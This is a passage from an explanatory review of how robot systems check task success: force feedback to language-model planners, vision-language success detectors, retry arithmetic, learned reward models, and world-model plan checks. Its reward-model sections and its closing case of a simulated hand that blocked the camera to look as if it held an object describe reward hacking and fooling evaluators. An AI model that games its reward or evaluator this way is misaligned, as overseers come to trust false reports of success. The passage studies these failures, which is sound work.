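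Another option is to give the model the feedback without translating it into words. *TacZero* (2026) gives a general-purpose vision-language model touch observations and camera images, and the model chooses the robot's movements for inserting a peg without extra training on touch. The smaller models' weak results with graphs suggest that how well this works depends heavily on the model.

### Programs that respond to force

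The planner can write a program in advance that measures the force and chooses the response, so it doesn't have to read every result itself. In *FORCA* (Tan, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which comes from the same laboratory as DoorBot, Claude Fable 5 writes such programs for a robot arm. A running program can read the force at the wrist 100 times a second and adjust the movement without calling the model. After each attempt, the model examines the force record and the images, looks for the cause of any failure and rewrites the program.

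The finished program operated a door handle successfully in all ten trials, while a program that the same model developed from images alone succeeded once. On a transparent drawer, whose handle is hard to locate by camera, the finished program succeeded ten times and the image-only program four times. Touching the door before grasping reduced the average error in the grasp position from 65 to 20 millimetres. Every attempt also left a record of where it failed, which makes the cause easier to find than knowing only that the attempt failed.

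Sun and colleagues compared the two approaches on their simulated tasks. Programs that GPT-6 Astra wrote in one go succeeded in 23% of trials without force and in 77% with it. When Astra instead chose each step after reading the last result, it succeeded in 57% without force and in 91% with it. A program that can respond to its own measurements therefore gets much of the benefit of feedback. Asking the model again helped most when something went wrong that the program had not been written to handle. The comparison somewhat favours the step-by-step version, because Sun and colleagues had tuned only that version.

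### When the report is wrong

A false report looks the same in a prompt as a true one. If the detector wrongly reports a firm grasp, the planner goes on to press a handle the robot isn't holding. Huang and colleagues note that a false report of failure leads to an unnecessary second attempt, while a false report of success hides the true state of the world from the planner. A later step may expose the error, for example when the gripper meets no resistance. The researchers also saw planners ignore feedback and propose actions with objects that weren't there.

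Huang and colleagues suggested including estimates of uncertainty in the reports. When Sun and colleagues added margins of error and warnings, the smaller models' success rate rose from 64% to 70%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The margins cover only measurement noise, so they don't help if the software misidentifies what it is measuring.

Tan and colleagues describe in detail a series of such misunderstandings at the door handle. At first, the camera placed the door three to four centimetres too close. When the hand touched the door, the program rejected the contact as an error because it relied more on the camera than on touch. The model rewrote the program to rely on touch. In the fourth and fifth attempts, the program classified movements that ended slightly short as blocked, and the handle never turned more than five degrees.

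By the sixteenth attempt, the program used a sharp rise in resistance to detect the end of the handle's travel. In one run, resistance rose sharply at 49.7 degrees, and the program wrongly treated this as the end. The latch on this door released only at 61 to 65 degrees, so the program pulled while the door was still latched. The model then changed the program to accept an end stop only beyond 65 degrees and to pull only after the force had dropped. The next four attempts succeeded.

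Each attempt took about 13 minutes, mostly for the model's reasoning, so reaching a working program took more than three and a half hours. The 65-degree figure is also specific to this handle, so the same rule could reject a real end stop on a door whose latch releases at 40 degrees.

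## A model that judges from video whether the task succeeded: Robot Utility Models

A robot working alone needs a way to detect whether the door has opened. DoorBot relied largely on its motor currents for this, but a robot without force readings has only its cameras. Researchers therefore often give a vision-language model the video of an attempt and ask it whether the task succeeded.

In *Robot Utility Models*, Etukuru, Naka and colleagues (2024) combined such a success detector with policies for five household tasks: opening doors, opening drawers, picking up tissues, picking up paper bags, and standing fallen bottles and cans upright. Each policy learned from 525 to 1,200 human demonstrations, most of them recorded with an iPhone on a hand-held gripper. The researchers then tested each policy in five places or with five objects not in its training data, ten times each.

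### The question about the door

After each attempt, GPT-4o receives every other frame from the robot's camera and a yes-or-no question. For doors, the question has two parts: whether the arm opens the door during the video, and whether it is grasping the handle in the last frame. If the answer is no, the robot returns to its starting position and tries again, for up to ten attempts in total.

The second part of the question guards against mistaking a slipped gripper for an opening door. But it also makes "no" the right answer if the robot opens the door and lets go, so the robot would start again in front of an open door. Unlike the question about drawers, this one also doesn't ask whether the door is still open at the end, so the literal answer would be "yes" even if the door opened and then swung shut with the gripper still on the handle.

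The policies succeeded in 74.4% of trials without retries and 90% with them. Successful trials took 1.31 attempts on average. With retries, the robot opened doors in 47 of 50 trials, and all three failures were at a kitchen trash cabinet. Its door has a hole, and GPT-4o sometimes judged the door open when it was closed. Retries raised the success rate for picking up paper bags by only four percentage points, because the robot's cameras often didn't show whether it had picked up the bag.

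In 4.8% of all trials, GPT-4o mistook a failure for a success. These errors made up about half of the remaining failures. Others happened because the robot could not try again, for example after it had knocked a bottle off the table.

### How much retrying can help

Suppose a robot opens a door on 70% of attempts, and its verifier accepts 95% of successes and 10% of failures. An attempt then ends in a correct "yes" 66.5% of the time and in a false "yes" 3% of the time. The other 30.5% of attempts lead to a retry. If the robot continues until it gets a "yes", the chance that the door is really open is

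*pa* ÷ (*pa* + (1 − *p*)*b*)

where *p* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, *a* the share of successes the verifier accepts, and *b* the share of failures it accepts. Here that is 0.665 ÷ 0.695, or about 95.7%. If the verifier accepts 30% of failures, the figure is about 88%. The table adds two less capable robots.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | True success after retries, 10% false acceptance | True success after retries, 30% false acceptance |
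|---|---|---|
| 70% | 96% | 88% |
| 30% | 80% | 58% |
| 10% | 51% | 26% |

By Bayes' rule, retrying multiplies the odds of success by *a* ÷ *b*, which is 9.5 in the first column and about 3.2 in the second. If the verifier accepts failures as often as successes, retrying doesn't improve the odds, however many attempts the robot makes.

The formula also gives a rough false acceptance rate for GPT-4o in the tests by Etukuru and colleagues. The 4.8% is a share of all trials, most of which had no failed attempt that GPT-4o could wrongly accept. If every attempt had the same chances and GPT-4o accepted every success, it must have accepted about 15% of failed attempts. The same assumptions predict 1.28 attempts per trial, close to the measured 1.31.

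### When a retry is not a fresh start

The calculation assumes that a failed attempt leaves the scene unchanged, that every attempt has the same chance of success, and that the verifier's errors are independent. Etukuru and colleagues similarly assume that a failure leaves the scene close to the scenes the policy was trained on, and that the robot can easily return to its starting position. If one failed attempt in five makes the task impossible, the calculated 95.7% drops to about 89%.

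A robot that keeps trying an impossible task will also tend to get a false "yes" eventually. If a locked door never opens and the verifier wrongly accepts 10% of failures, the chance of at least one false acceptance in ten attempts is 65%. If it wrongly accepts 30%, the chance is 97%. The robot then reports that it has opened a door that is still locked. A lower limit on attempts reduces this risk, but the robot will give up on some doors it would have opened with more tries.

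*AutoEval* (2025) tests policies without constant supervision. It uses a trained detector to check whether each trial succeeded and a second policy to restore the scene before the next one, and it calls a person when it detects certain faults. After a door-opening trial, the second policy would pull the door shut.

Restoring the scene doesn't help if the verifier makes the same mistake every time. A false acceptance rate of 10% could mean that each failure has a one in ten chance of being accepted, or that the verifier accepts every failure at one door in ten and none at the others. In the second case, after retrying, the robot actually succeeds 100% of the time at nine of the ten doors and 69% of the time at the tenth. The average, about 97%, is slightly better than before, but retrying is useless at the tenth door. The trash cabinet may have been like the tenth door.

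### How accurate the judges are now

Since GPT-4o came out in 2024, researchers have compared many success detectors on the same videos. Most of these comparisons report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that a detector judges correctly. Guessing scores 50%, even if most of the videos show failures. Plain accuracy can be misleading on such videos. One specialist detector's published accuracy was 80.6%, but 79.7% of the attempts in that set were failures, so always answering "failure" would have scored almost as well. On a balanced set, the detector judged 28 out of 30 successes to be failures.

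That example comes from *FailBench* (Navasardyan, Danielyan and Davtyan, 2026), which tested 13 detectors on 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best, Gemini 3 Flash, had an average balanced accuracy of 77%, so it was wrong about a quarter of the time. GPT-4o had 69%. Detectors did best when they could judge success from how an object moved. None exceeded 60% on assembly tasks, where success may depend on whether a peg is fully in its hole. A latch that hasn't quite released is probably a similar problem, since very little of it shows in the picture.

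The researchers also read the written reasoning behind some of Gemma-4-31B-it's mistakes. The model often wrote that the outcome was uncertain and then answered "success" anyway. When a toy lay at the mouth of a drawer, it wrote "Is it in the drawer or just at the drawer?" without settling the question. This informal reading of a small sample suggests that the model accepted attempts unless it found proof of failure. More reasoning doesn't seem to help, because the model's wrong answers came with longer reasoning than its right ones. Cropping the video to the region that decided the outcome raised Gemini 3 Flash's score by 2.3 points.

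Chen (2026) tested newer models in *RoboJev*. RoboJev is a vision-language model that Chen trained to judge robot videos. Its training data included attempts by a low-cost arm, the SO-101. The table shows balanced accuracy on new attempts by this arm and on videos from labs and robot set-ups that were not in RoboJev's robot training data.

| Model | SO-101 arm (268 attempts) | Other labs and set-ups (459 attempts) |
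|---|---|---|
| RoboJev-27B | 95.2% | 78.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 93.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 92.8% | 79.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.9% | 73.9% |

The comparison between models is uneven because RoboJev received ten frames from the main camera, plus any final views from other cameras, while the three general-purpose models received four frames. But every model did much worse on the second set, including those Chen had not trained on the first, so a detector's score on one robot is a poor guide to its score on another.

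Special training doesn't remove this problem. In the other labs, the model that Chen developed RoboJev from scored 79.4% with the same images, slightly more than RoboJev. Navasardyan and colleagues likewise compared five specialist detectors with their original models. All five did worse than those models across the 14 sources, though the difference was negligible for two.

Some videos don't show whether the task succeeded. Chen had one person label 200 videos from the robotics community, and the outcome of 65 was too unclear to count as success or failure. A verifier that must output yes or no has to label such videos without enough evidence.

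The retry calculation needs separate accuracy rates for successes and failures, not just balanced accuracy. Pacaud and colleagues report both for Guardian, which correctly identified 91% of successful executions and 76% of failed ones, so it accepted 24% of failures. With a robot that succeeds on 70% of attempts, retries would raise true success to about 90%. But Guardian's two rates come from test sets that include its own benchmarks. Its balanced accuracy was only 63% in the wider comparison by Navasardyan and colleagues, so a robot in a new building would probably gain less.

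### When the verdict becomes a reward

A false acceptance during a retry loop spoils one task. If the verdict is also the reward in reinforcement learning, it influences what the robot does in later tasks, so it matters whether the verifier's errors are random or systematic.

Suppose first that the verifier accepts a share *b* of all failures at random, whatever the robot did wrong. The average reward is then

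*b* + (*a* − *b*)*p*

which still rises with the true success rate *p* as long as *a* is greater than *b*. The best way to earn reward is still to open the door. The errors only make better and worse grips harder to tell apart. To distinguish two grips that each work about half the time, the robot needs roughly 1.6 times as many attempts at 30% false acceptance as at 10%.

Now suppose the robot must open the left-hand door of a cupboard, but the verifier accepts 95% of attempts that open either door and 10% of attempts that open neither. The left-hand door is stiff and opens on 60% of attempts, while the right-hand door opens on 90%. The average reward is then 0.61 for pulling the left-hand door and 0.87 for pulling the right-hand one. Training will teach the robot to open the wrong door, and more attempts will make it do so more consistently.

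False acceptances are especially common at the start of training, when most attempts fail. If a robot succeeds 10% of the time and its verifier accepts 95% of successes and 10% of failures, nearly half of the rewards go to failures. In a simulation study, *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026), 238 of 500 attempts flagged as successes in one task had actually failed, as had 159 of 500 in another.

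### Training a real arm to open a drawer

Automatic labels can still teach a robot a lot. In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to improve a policy on a real robot arm, with rewards from three sources. One was a person, who watched each attempt and gave 1 for success and 0 for failure. The other two were vision-language models, which scored a video of each attempt from 1 to 5. One model was Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, and the other was the researchers' own RoboReward 8B.

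Training lasted 6,000 steps for each task, with at most 70 steps per attempt. The table shows how often each policy then succeeded in 20 trials.

| Source of the reward | Pull a drawer open | Put a toy monkey on a towel |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 10% | 5% |
| Person | 90% | 75% |
| RoboReward 8B | 80% | 50% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 45% | 10% |

With only 20 trials, the drawer results for the person and RoboReward (18 successes and 16) are too close to show that the person's labels were better. The improvement from 2 successes to 16 is much clearer. RoboReward had never seen either task in this setting, but its training data included many failures that the researchers had made from videos of successes, either by cutting a video short or by pairing it with an instruction the robot had not carried out.

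Lee and colleagues also found in simulation that more accurate reward models led to more successful policies, with a correlation of 0.83, so average accuracy is a sensible first test of a reward model. But RoboReward 8B had a balanced accuracy of only 62% in the comparison by Navasardyan and colleagues. Evidently, a reward model can do badly across many robots and tasks and still be good enough to train a particular arm to open a drawer.

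### The wrong drawer

Average accuracy can also hide a consistent error that training then makes worse. *Robometer* (2026), which presents another reward model, reports that RoboReward often gave the maximum score when a robot handled the wrong object instead of the intended bowl. *CriticHack* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness in Robometer and measured what a policy learned from it.

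The robot had to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. In simulation, training on Robometer's scores raised the true success rate by 10.2 percentage points, from 17.2%. Wrong-drawer failures, in which the robot failed at the task but opened the upper drawer, also rose by 10.9 points, from 14.1%. Training on the simulator's own record of success raised the success rate by 13.9 points and left wrong-drawer failures almost unchanged. The success rate improved steadily with both rewards, so tracking it alone would not have revealed the increase in wrong-drawer failures.

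The reason is that training compares each attempt with the others the policy makes. Most failures at the start achieved very little and got low scores, while opening the wrong drawer looked like progress. The training method also penalizes a policy for moving far from its starting behaviour. In theory, the best policy under such a penalty changes the frequency of each kind of attempt as follows:

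new share ∝ old share × *e*^(score ÷ *β*)

where *β* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose 17% of attempts open the right drawer, 14% open the wrong one and 69% open neither. If the first two kinds score 0.8, the third scores 0.2 and *β* is 0.5, the new shares are about 33%, 27% and 40%. Correct and wrong openings both nearly double, although the wrong drawer never scored higher than the right one.

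Robometer had seemed accurate before training. Given a randomly chosen success and failure, it scored the success higher 85% of the time. When the failure involved the wrong drawer, that rate fell to 54%, little better than chance. Such failures were too rare to lower the average much.

Luo and colleagues then ran the policies on a real arm without further training, with 120 trials for each row of this table.

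| Reward during training in simulation | Opened the right drawer | Failed, but opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 10.8% | 8.3% |
| Robometer's scores | 17.5% | 24.2% |
| The simulator's record of success | 20.0% | 10.0% |
| Robometer's scores on corrected images | 18.3% | 10.8% |

For the last row, the researchers redrew each video before scoring it, putting every object not named in the instruction back in its original position. An attempt that opened the upper drawer no longer scored well, because the redrawn video looked as if nothing had happened. This method needs no human labels, but it requires a way to redraw the scene.

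Another approach is to train the verifier on difficult failures. *PAKT* (2026) describes success detectors for tasks such as inserting a memory module into a computer, each trained on about 1,500 images of success and 3,000 of failure. The failures deliberately include near misses, such as a module that is only partly inserted or touches the wrong slot. *Harnessing VLM in Embodied RL* (2026) trained a real arm on three tasks, including closing a drawer. In those tests, RoboReward had trouble telling near misses from successes, and the robot's success rate did not reliably improve. The paper's own detector could replace the success labels a person would enter on a keyboard, but people still stepped in to guide the robot during training.

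Luo and colleagues also propose checking, before training starts, whether any kind of failure scores higher on average than the attempts it could replace. In a cube-stacking task, they used this check to predict which of three arrangements would cause trouble. Training in that arrangement raised the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube from 20% to 69%, while the other two showed no such increase. However, somebody has to think of each kind of failure before it can be checked, so a check for wrong drawers would not catch a robot that opens the right door and bends its lever.

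## Predicting the result before the robot moves: FOREWARN and Verify2Act

A success detector judges an attempt after the robot has made it. This is too late to prevent harm if the attempt shatters a glass door or knocks someone over.

Programmers can get around this problem by running new software in a sandbox, a sealed-off environment where it can't damage anything, or by doing a dry run that lists the changes without making them. They can also test it offline on recorded data, and restore a backup if something still goes wrong. Robots have less reliable counterparts to most of these methods. A simulator only estimates how stiff a hinge is, and a robot's log records what its sensors detected, which may differ from what happened. Physical damage, such as a broken window, can't be undone by restoring a backup.

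A programmer can usually pause a program while someone investigates a problem, but with a robot, even stopping can be dangerous. If it lets go of a spring-loaded door halfway, the door may swing shut on someone walking through.

A world model's prediction is also only an estimate, but if it shows a bad result, the robot can drop the plan before anything breaks.

### Predict first, then judge

*From Foresight to Forethought* (Wu, Tian and colleagues, 2025) presents FOREWARN, a system for policies that have learned a suitable movement but don't reliably choose it. In one task, a robot arm picks up a cup. Its policy learned from 100 demonstrations, half grasping the cup by the handle and half by the rim, with a finger inside. Both grasps lift the cup, but a guest who asked for water will prefer the handle.

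FOREWARN chooses a movement in four steps:

1. The policy proposes 100 movement plans, and software groups them into six typical ones.
2. A world model predicts the result of each plan as a series of compact numerical states.
3. A vision-language model turns each series into a description, for example that the robot grasps the cup by the handle.
4. The same model reads the six descriptions and the user's instruction and picks a plan, which the robot carries out.

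In principle, the system is looking for

best plan = the candidate with the highest expected *R*(result, instruction)

where *R* measures how well a result fits the instruction. The world model supplies the result and the vision-language model supplies the judgement.

"Expected" means averaged over everything that might happen, but FOREWARN uses only the most likely prediction for each plan. Suppose a grip on a door lever holds 70% of the time, and the door slams whenever the grip slips. The most likely result is that the grip holds, so the vision-language model would receive a favourable description with no mention of the slam.

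### Why motor commands are hard to judge

The plans themselves would be hard for a vision-language model to judge, although giving it only the plans would be simpler. A plan consists of rows of numbers for the gripper's position, rotation and opening width, and vision-language models learn mostly from text and images. The numbers also contain no information about objects such as a handle. To judge a plan, the model has to work out where the gripper will go, what it will touch and how that object will move.

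Wu and colleagues tested this by asking models to describe what the robot would do and checking the descriptions against what it did. The first three rows of the table show versions of Llama 3.2 that they trained on such descriptions, and the last two show GPT-4o without extra training.

| What the model received | Correct descriptions, cup | Correct descriptions, bag of chips |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted states (FOREWARN) | 87% | 75% |
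| States computed from what really happened | 92% | 77% |
| Current image and motor commands as text | 37% | 36% |
| Predicted images | 36% | 33% |
| Images of what really happened | 61% | 43% |

The world model's predictions were almost as useful as the real outcome, while training on motor commands didn't get the model beyond 37%. GPT-4o often got details of contact wrong even with the real images. In one example, it described the gripper as holding the edge of the bag when the gripper was holding the middle, which can crush the chips. The last two rows probably understate what a current model could do.

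### When the instruction changes

The researchers then had the robot carry out the chosen plans. Besides the cup task, it had to pick up a bag of chips without crushing them and put a fork in a bowl while keeping it clean enough to eat with. In a second round, they changed the instructions so that a different movement was right. For example, the cup's handle was covered in oil, so the robot had to use the rim. The table gives the success rate with the original instruction, then with the changed one.

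| How the robot chose its plan | Cup | Bag | Fork |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 30% / 50% | 20% / 40% | 10% / 30% |
| FOREWARN | 80% / 80% | 70% / 70% | 70% / 60% |
| Descriptions based on motor commands | 40% / 30% | 20% / 50% | 20% / 20% |
| Vision-language model trained to name the successful plans | 80% / 30% | 40% / 40% | 50% / 30% |
| Classifier trained to label predicted states as success or failure | 80% / 0% | 70% / 10% | 70% / 20% |

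The paper reports 20 trials, but its margins of error are consistent with ten trials per result, so a difference of one or two successes means little. The classifier's drop in performance is much too large to be chance. It did as well as FOREWARN while the instructions stayed the same, because it had learned which results counted as success, but it kept choosing the handle when the handle became oily.

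The user wanted something different, but the physics of grasping the cup was the same. FOREWARN can handle this because it uses the instruction only after making its predictions. The same predictions about opening a door could serve a user who wants it wide open and another who wants it open just a crack.

Choosing a plan took 3.7 seconds, of which the world model needed only 0.1. The version that read motor commands took 22 seconds.

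If all six plans are bad, FOREWARN still picks one. Wu and colleagues list detecting such cases as future work. They traced most of the system's failures to imprecise predictions by the world model, which had learned from only 300 recordings per task.

### Testing a plan on imagined blocks

FOREWARN compares different ways of making one movement, while *Verify2Act* (Eze and Crick, 2026) checks plans made of several skills. Its low-cost robot arm moved coloured blocks on a table. It could put a block in a bin, on top of another block, or to the left or right of one.

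GPT-4o receives a camera image and a goal, such as "put the red block to the left of the blue block", and proposes three plans. A world model then predicts the scene after each skill as numerical features of small image patches. These features are much quicker to compute than a realistic picture and still show where each block is.

A critic, a learned model that scores these predictions, does two things. It checks whether each predicted scene follows plausibly from the one before, and it estimates the probability that the last scene meets the goal. The system discards a plan if any step scores below 0.5 for plausibility or if the critic's uncertainty reaches 0.85. It scores the remaining plans as follows:

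score = *α* × probability that the goal is met + (1 − *α*) × average plausibility

The robot carries out the best plan if its score is at least 0.5. Otherwise GPT-4o reconsiders and proposes new plans, up to twice.

This threshold can pass plans that are unlikely to meet the goal. If *α* were 0.5, a plan with a plausibility of 0.9 and only a 20% chance of meeting the goal would score 0.55 and pass. If no plan has passed after the second revision, the robot carries out an unverified one anyway. That is reasonable with wooden blocks, where a mistake takes a few seconds to fix, but a robot about to push a glass door should stop and ask somebody.

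### A correct plan and a finished task

Eze and Crick compared Verify2Act with GPT-4o alone and with two other world models. One predicts whole images. The second, RLA-WM, predicts image features as Verify2Act does, but has no memory of earlier frames and links actions to the scene less precisely. All four set-ups used the same movement skills, and each made 60 attempts across six tasks.

| | GPT-4o alone | Predicted images | RLA-WM | Verify2Act |
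|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 53.3% | 46.7% | 61.7% | 83.3% |
| Plan correct | 93.3% | 93.3% | 95.0% | 100% |
| Single steps that succeeded | 69.2% | 61.5% | 73.0% | 82.5% |
| Time per planning call | 3.4 s | 30.0 s | 28.4 s | 24.0 s |
| Time per attempt | 81 s | 107 s | 126 s | 109 s |

A plan counts as correct if it would meet the goal provided every skill worked. GPT-4o's plans were wrong in only four of 60 attempts, so better planning could have saved at most four. Yet Verify2Act completed 18 more attempts than GPT-4o alone. The other 14 came from fewer fumbled grasps and placements. (The paper puts GPT-4o's execution failures at 43.3% of attempts, but with 32 successes and four wrong plans they can't exceed 40%.)

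It isn't clear why verification should have made the skills work better. The world model learned from a simulation of the table that left out the arm. Blocks simply moved to their new places with small random errors and then settled. The model could therefore have learned that some placements are unstable, but not that a gripper can drop a block. Perhaps the chosen plans involved easier placements, or the starting positions happened to be easier. The 83.3% is a real result for the whole system, but it doesn't show that all of the improvement came from better plans.

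Even a correct plan is less likely to succeed as it gets longer, because each step can fail. Suppose a robot at a door has a correct plan with four steps (approach, grasp, unlock, open), and each succeeds 82.5% of the time, independently of the others. The robot gets through the door about 46% of the time (0.825⁴). Checking the plan again would not improve this rate, since the plan is already correct. If the robot notices every failed step and can repeat it once without having disturbed anything, the rate rises to about 88%.

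Verification also made each planning call take about seven times as long as with GPT-4o alone, although a whole attempt took only about a third longer. That is a long delay for a few better plans when GPT-4o is already right 93% of the time and mistakes are harmless. The delay would be easier to justify if wrong plans caused damage.

A better test of the critic is whether its verdict predicts the result. With RLA-WM, it barely did. The robot carried out 38% of the plans unverified, and those succeeded slightly more often (67%) than the verified ones (59%). The same comparison isn't possible for Verify2Act's own critic, because it accepted every plan that the robot carried out. But the researchers also had the models rank every valid plan in 42 real scenes, without moving the arm. Verify2Act ranked a correct plan first in 71.4% of scenes when it used the camera image directly, and in 97.6%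 when software first redrew the scene to look like the simulation. RLA-WM did so in 23.8% and 71.4%, and guessing would give about 6%.

In a harder simulated task, fitting nuts onto pegs amid clutter, only 61.8% of the plans that Verify2Act's critic accepted succeeded. The system still completed 58% of episodes, compared with 17% for GPT-4o alone. In the version that predicted whole images, 78.9% of accepted plans succeeded, but each prediction took 5.1 seconds instead of 0.08.

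Eze and Crick say they haven't tested objects with moving parts, such as doors. Doors may well be harder, since a camera often can't show whether one is bolted.

### Scoring actions without predicting results

Some verifiers skip the prediction and evaluate the proposed action directly. In *Think Twice, Act Once* (2026), Singhi, Bialas and colleagues apply this to household tasks in simulation. At each step, a policy proposes 16 actions, such as "pick up the apple", each with written reasoning. A verifier evaluates each proposal five times and outputs yes or no each time. The robot takes the action with the most yeses.

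The verifier had to learn from mistakes, but the training data contained only successful runs. So the researchers used OpenAI's o3 model to write failed versions, in which the robot picked up the wrong object, put it in the wrong place, or skipped a necessary step, such as finding a tennis racket before picking it up. With the trained verifier, success rose from 65% to 71% on one set of tasks and from 44% to 49% on another. The same model without this training did not raise success (64% and 44%).

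A version of the verifier that received no images did about as well, at 71% and 47.5%. Singhi and colleagues suggest that the written reasoning already describes the scene. If so, the verifier mostly checks whether an action makes sense given the policy's own description, and like any text-only check, it can fail when that description is wrong. The simulator also carried out every chosen action perfectly, so the improvement came from choosing better actions, and the study did not test failures in carrying them out, such as dropping an apple.

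*RoboMonkey* (Kwok, Agia and colleagues, 2025) scores motor commands instead. Its verifier, a vision-language model with seven billion parameters, learned from 20 million pairs of movements. In each pair, the better movement was the one closer to what a human demonstrator had done in the same situation. On a real arm, using the verifier to choose the best of 16 movements at each step raised success on unfamiliar tasks from 35% to 60%, with 40 trials each.

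This is compatible with the FOREWARN result, in which a vision-language model made little sense of motor commands. That model had learned from a few hundred recordings and had to describe what would happen, whereas RoboMonkey's verifier only has to recognize movements similar to a demonstrator's. The verifier is also faster, at about 0.65 seconds per decision, though that is still too slow for tasks that need rapid control. Because it scores movements by their similarity to demonstrations, it can give a low score to an unusual movement that would work, and it will score yanking a door highly if every demonstrator did so.

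### The best of many includes the luckiest

More candidates make it more likely that at least one is good. In the household tasks, Singhi and colleagues found a correct action among two proposals 68% of the time and among ten 89% of the time, as judged by o3. But more candidates also give the verifier more chances to make a mistake, and choosing the highest score favours candidates that the verifier has overrated.

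Suppose half of a policy's proposed pulls would open the door, and the verifier scores these 0.90. Another 40% would clearly fail, and it scores these 0.20. The remaining 10% would slide off the lever, but the verifier misclassifies them as successful and scores them 0.95. If the verifier accepts anything above 0.5, it classifies about 90% of the pulls correctly. But if the robot always executes the highest-scoring pull, it succeeds only when the candidates include a good pull and no misclassified ones. With *N* candidates, the probability of this is 0.9^*N* − 0.4^*N*.

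| Candidates | Chance that the chosen pull opens the door |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 65% |
| 4 | 63% |
| 8 | 43% |
| 16 | 19% |

With 16 candidate pulls, the robot does worse than if it had taken the first one. Random errors are less harmful. If the errors and the pulls' true quality follow bell curves of equal width, on average half of the winner's lead in score is error, but the rest is real, so choosing still helps.

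Kwok and colleagues observed the harmful pattern in V-GPS, an earlier verifier that scores actions by their predicted future reward. They had verifiers choose among up to 64 movements in 1,000 recorded situations and measured how far each choice was from the demonstrator's movement. V-GPS's choices got worse with more than eight options. RoboMonkey's kept improving, and with 64 options its error was 21% lower than the error of the policy's single default choice. This is encouraging, but RoboMonkey's verifier was also trained to favor movements close to the demonstrator's, so the test couldn't reveal cases where resembling the demonstrator is the wrong goal.

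World models have this problem too. When a world model predicts the results of many pulls, the pull with the best predicted result may be the one the model is most wrong about. FOREWARN compares only six plans and Verify2Act three, which limits this risk but also the chance of finding a good plan. *Tiresias* (Wu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) starts with 128 plans, cuts them to eight using only the instruction and the movements, and predicts images only for those eight. Wu, Dong and colleagues report diminishing returns from predicting images for more plans.

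### Predictions come from past results

A world model's prediction can stand in for a trial because the model has learned from the outcomes of earlier trials and can apply what it learned to a new situation. FOREWARN trained its model on trials with a real arm, deliberately including failures so that the model could predict bad results as well as good ones. Verify2Act trained its model on trials in a simulator, but people had built the simulator's physics and matched its blocks and camera to the real table.

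Without physical feedback, the model's prediction is a guess. If every door in the training data was unlocked, the model will probably predict that a locked door will open too. It may do so with high confidence, because the image looks like hundreds of others in which the door opened.

A world model can also learn the wrong things from suitable recordings. Li, Ye and colleagues (2026) point out in *Language-Forcing* that training a model to predict images can give too much weight to large changes that don't matter, such as a shift in viewpoint, and too little to small ones that do, such as a hand's first contact with a handle. They added written descriptions of how far the task had progressed during training. In simulation, this raised a humanoid robot's success rate at opening a door from 91% to 97%.

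Data is scarcest for the accidents that make prediction necessary. Researchers can let a robot drop cups repeatedly to collect data, but they can't let it swing doors into people. They can simulate such accidents or stage them with a dummy, although both methods give only estimates. The robot can also gather some of the missing evidence at the door by pulling gently for a centimetre and comparing the movement with the prediction. If the door moves less than predicted, the model is wrong about something, and the robot can stop while the door is still nearly closed. This test won't reveal somebody standing behind a door that opens away from the robot, so the robot needs another view or a person to check for that.

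## When success is only apparent: the simulated robot hand

A second view can also matter after the robot has acted, because a failed attempt may look successful on camera. The best-known example comes from the training method that Christiano and colleagues published in 2017, in which people compare short video clips. OpenAI's announcement of that work, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes a simulated robot learning to grasp objects.

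The program learned the reward function from people's choices between clips, and it selected more comparisons where its predictions of the better clip were least certain. This worked well for a simulated backflip, which took about 900 choices and less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy gathered about 70 hours of simulated experience.

In the grasping task, the robot learned to put its hand between the camera and the object. This made the hand look to the evaluators as if it was holding the object, so their choices rewarded the position even though the hand wasn't holding anything. OpenAI then added thick white lines to the scene to make depth easier to judge.

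Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, describe the object as a ball and say that the evaluators made the mistake only some of the time. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning, point out that the evaluators saw the scene from a single perspective. From one perspective, everything along a line of sight appears at the same spot in the image. If the ball is a metre from the camera and the hand stops 30 centimetres in front of it on the same line of sight, the hand appears where a grasping hand would, but about 1.4 times as large. An attentive evaluator could notice the difference in size, but the clips were only a second or two long. The white lines gave evaluators something to compare the hand with.

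OpenAI describes the case in only a few sentences and doesn't say how often the robot did this before or after the change. The case shows that the problem can occur and that a simple cue solved it once. The robot didn't need any notion of an evaluator, although OpenAI writes that such policies "trick the evaluators". Positions that earned a reward became more frequent, including this one.

### Rewarding the picture

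The evaluators could reward only what they observed. If *s* is the state of the world and *O*(*s*) is what the evaluator sees of it, the reward has the form

reward = *f*(*O*(*s*))

Two states that look the same therefore earn the same reward, so training favours whichever is easier to reach. Suppose the hand succeeds in 20% of its attempts to grasp the ball and 90% of its attempts to get in front of it. If the two look identical, getting in front earns 4.5 times as much reward on average. The picture is a proxy for the grasp, a measurable stand-in for what people want.

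A proxy can also fail even when the picture contains the answer. In the drawer experiments by Luo and colleagues, training on Robometer's scores made both correct and wrong openings more frequent. They also ran a simpler form of training, in which the policy's movements started from one of 24 fixed patterns of random noise and training could only choose among those patterns, which let it pick out whatever scored highest. In one such run, wrong openings almost completely replaced correct ones.

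| Policy, 64 simulated trials | Average Robometer score | Opened the right drawer | Failed, but opened the wrong drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.30 | 12 | 8 |
| Trained on Robometer's scores | 0.79 | 4 | 54 |
| Trained on the simulator's record of success | 0.62 | 54 | 1 |

The policy with the highest score was the worst of the three at the task.

A door sensor can go wrong in a similar way. A common type has a magnet on the door and a switch on the frame, and the switch signals "open" when the magnet moves away. If the robot's elbow knocks the magnet off, the sensor signals "open" although the door is shut.

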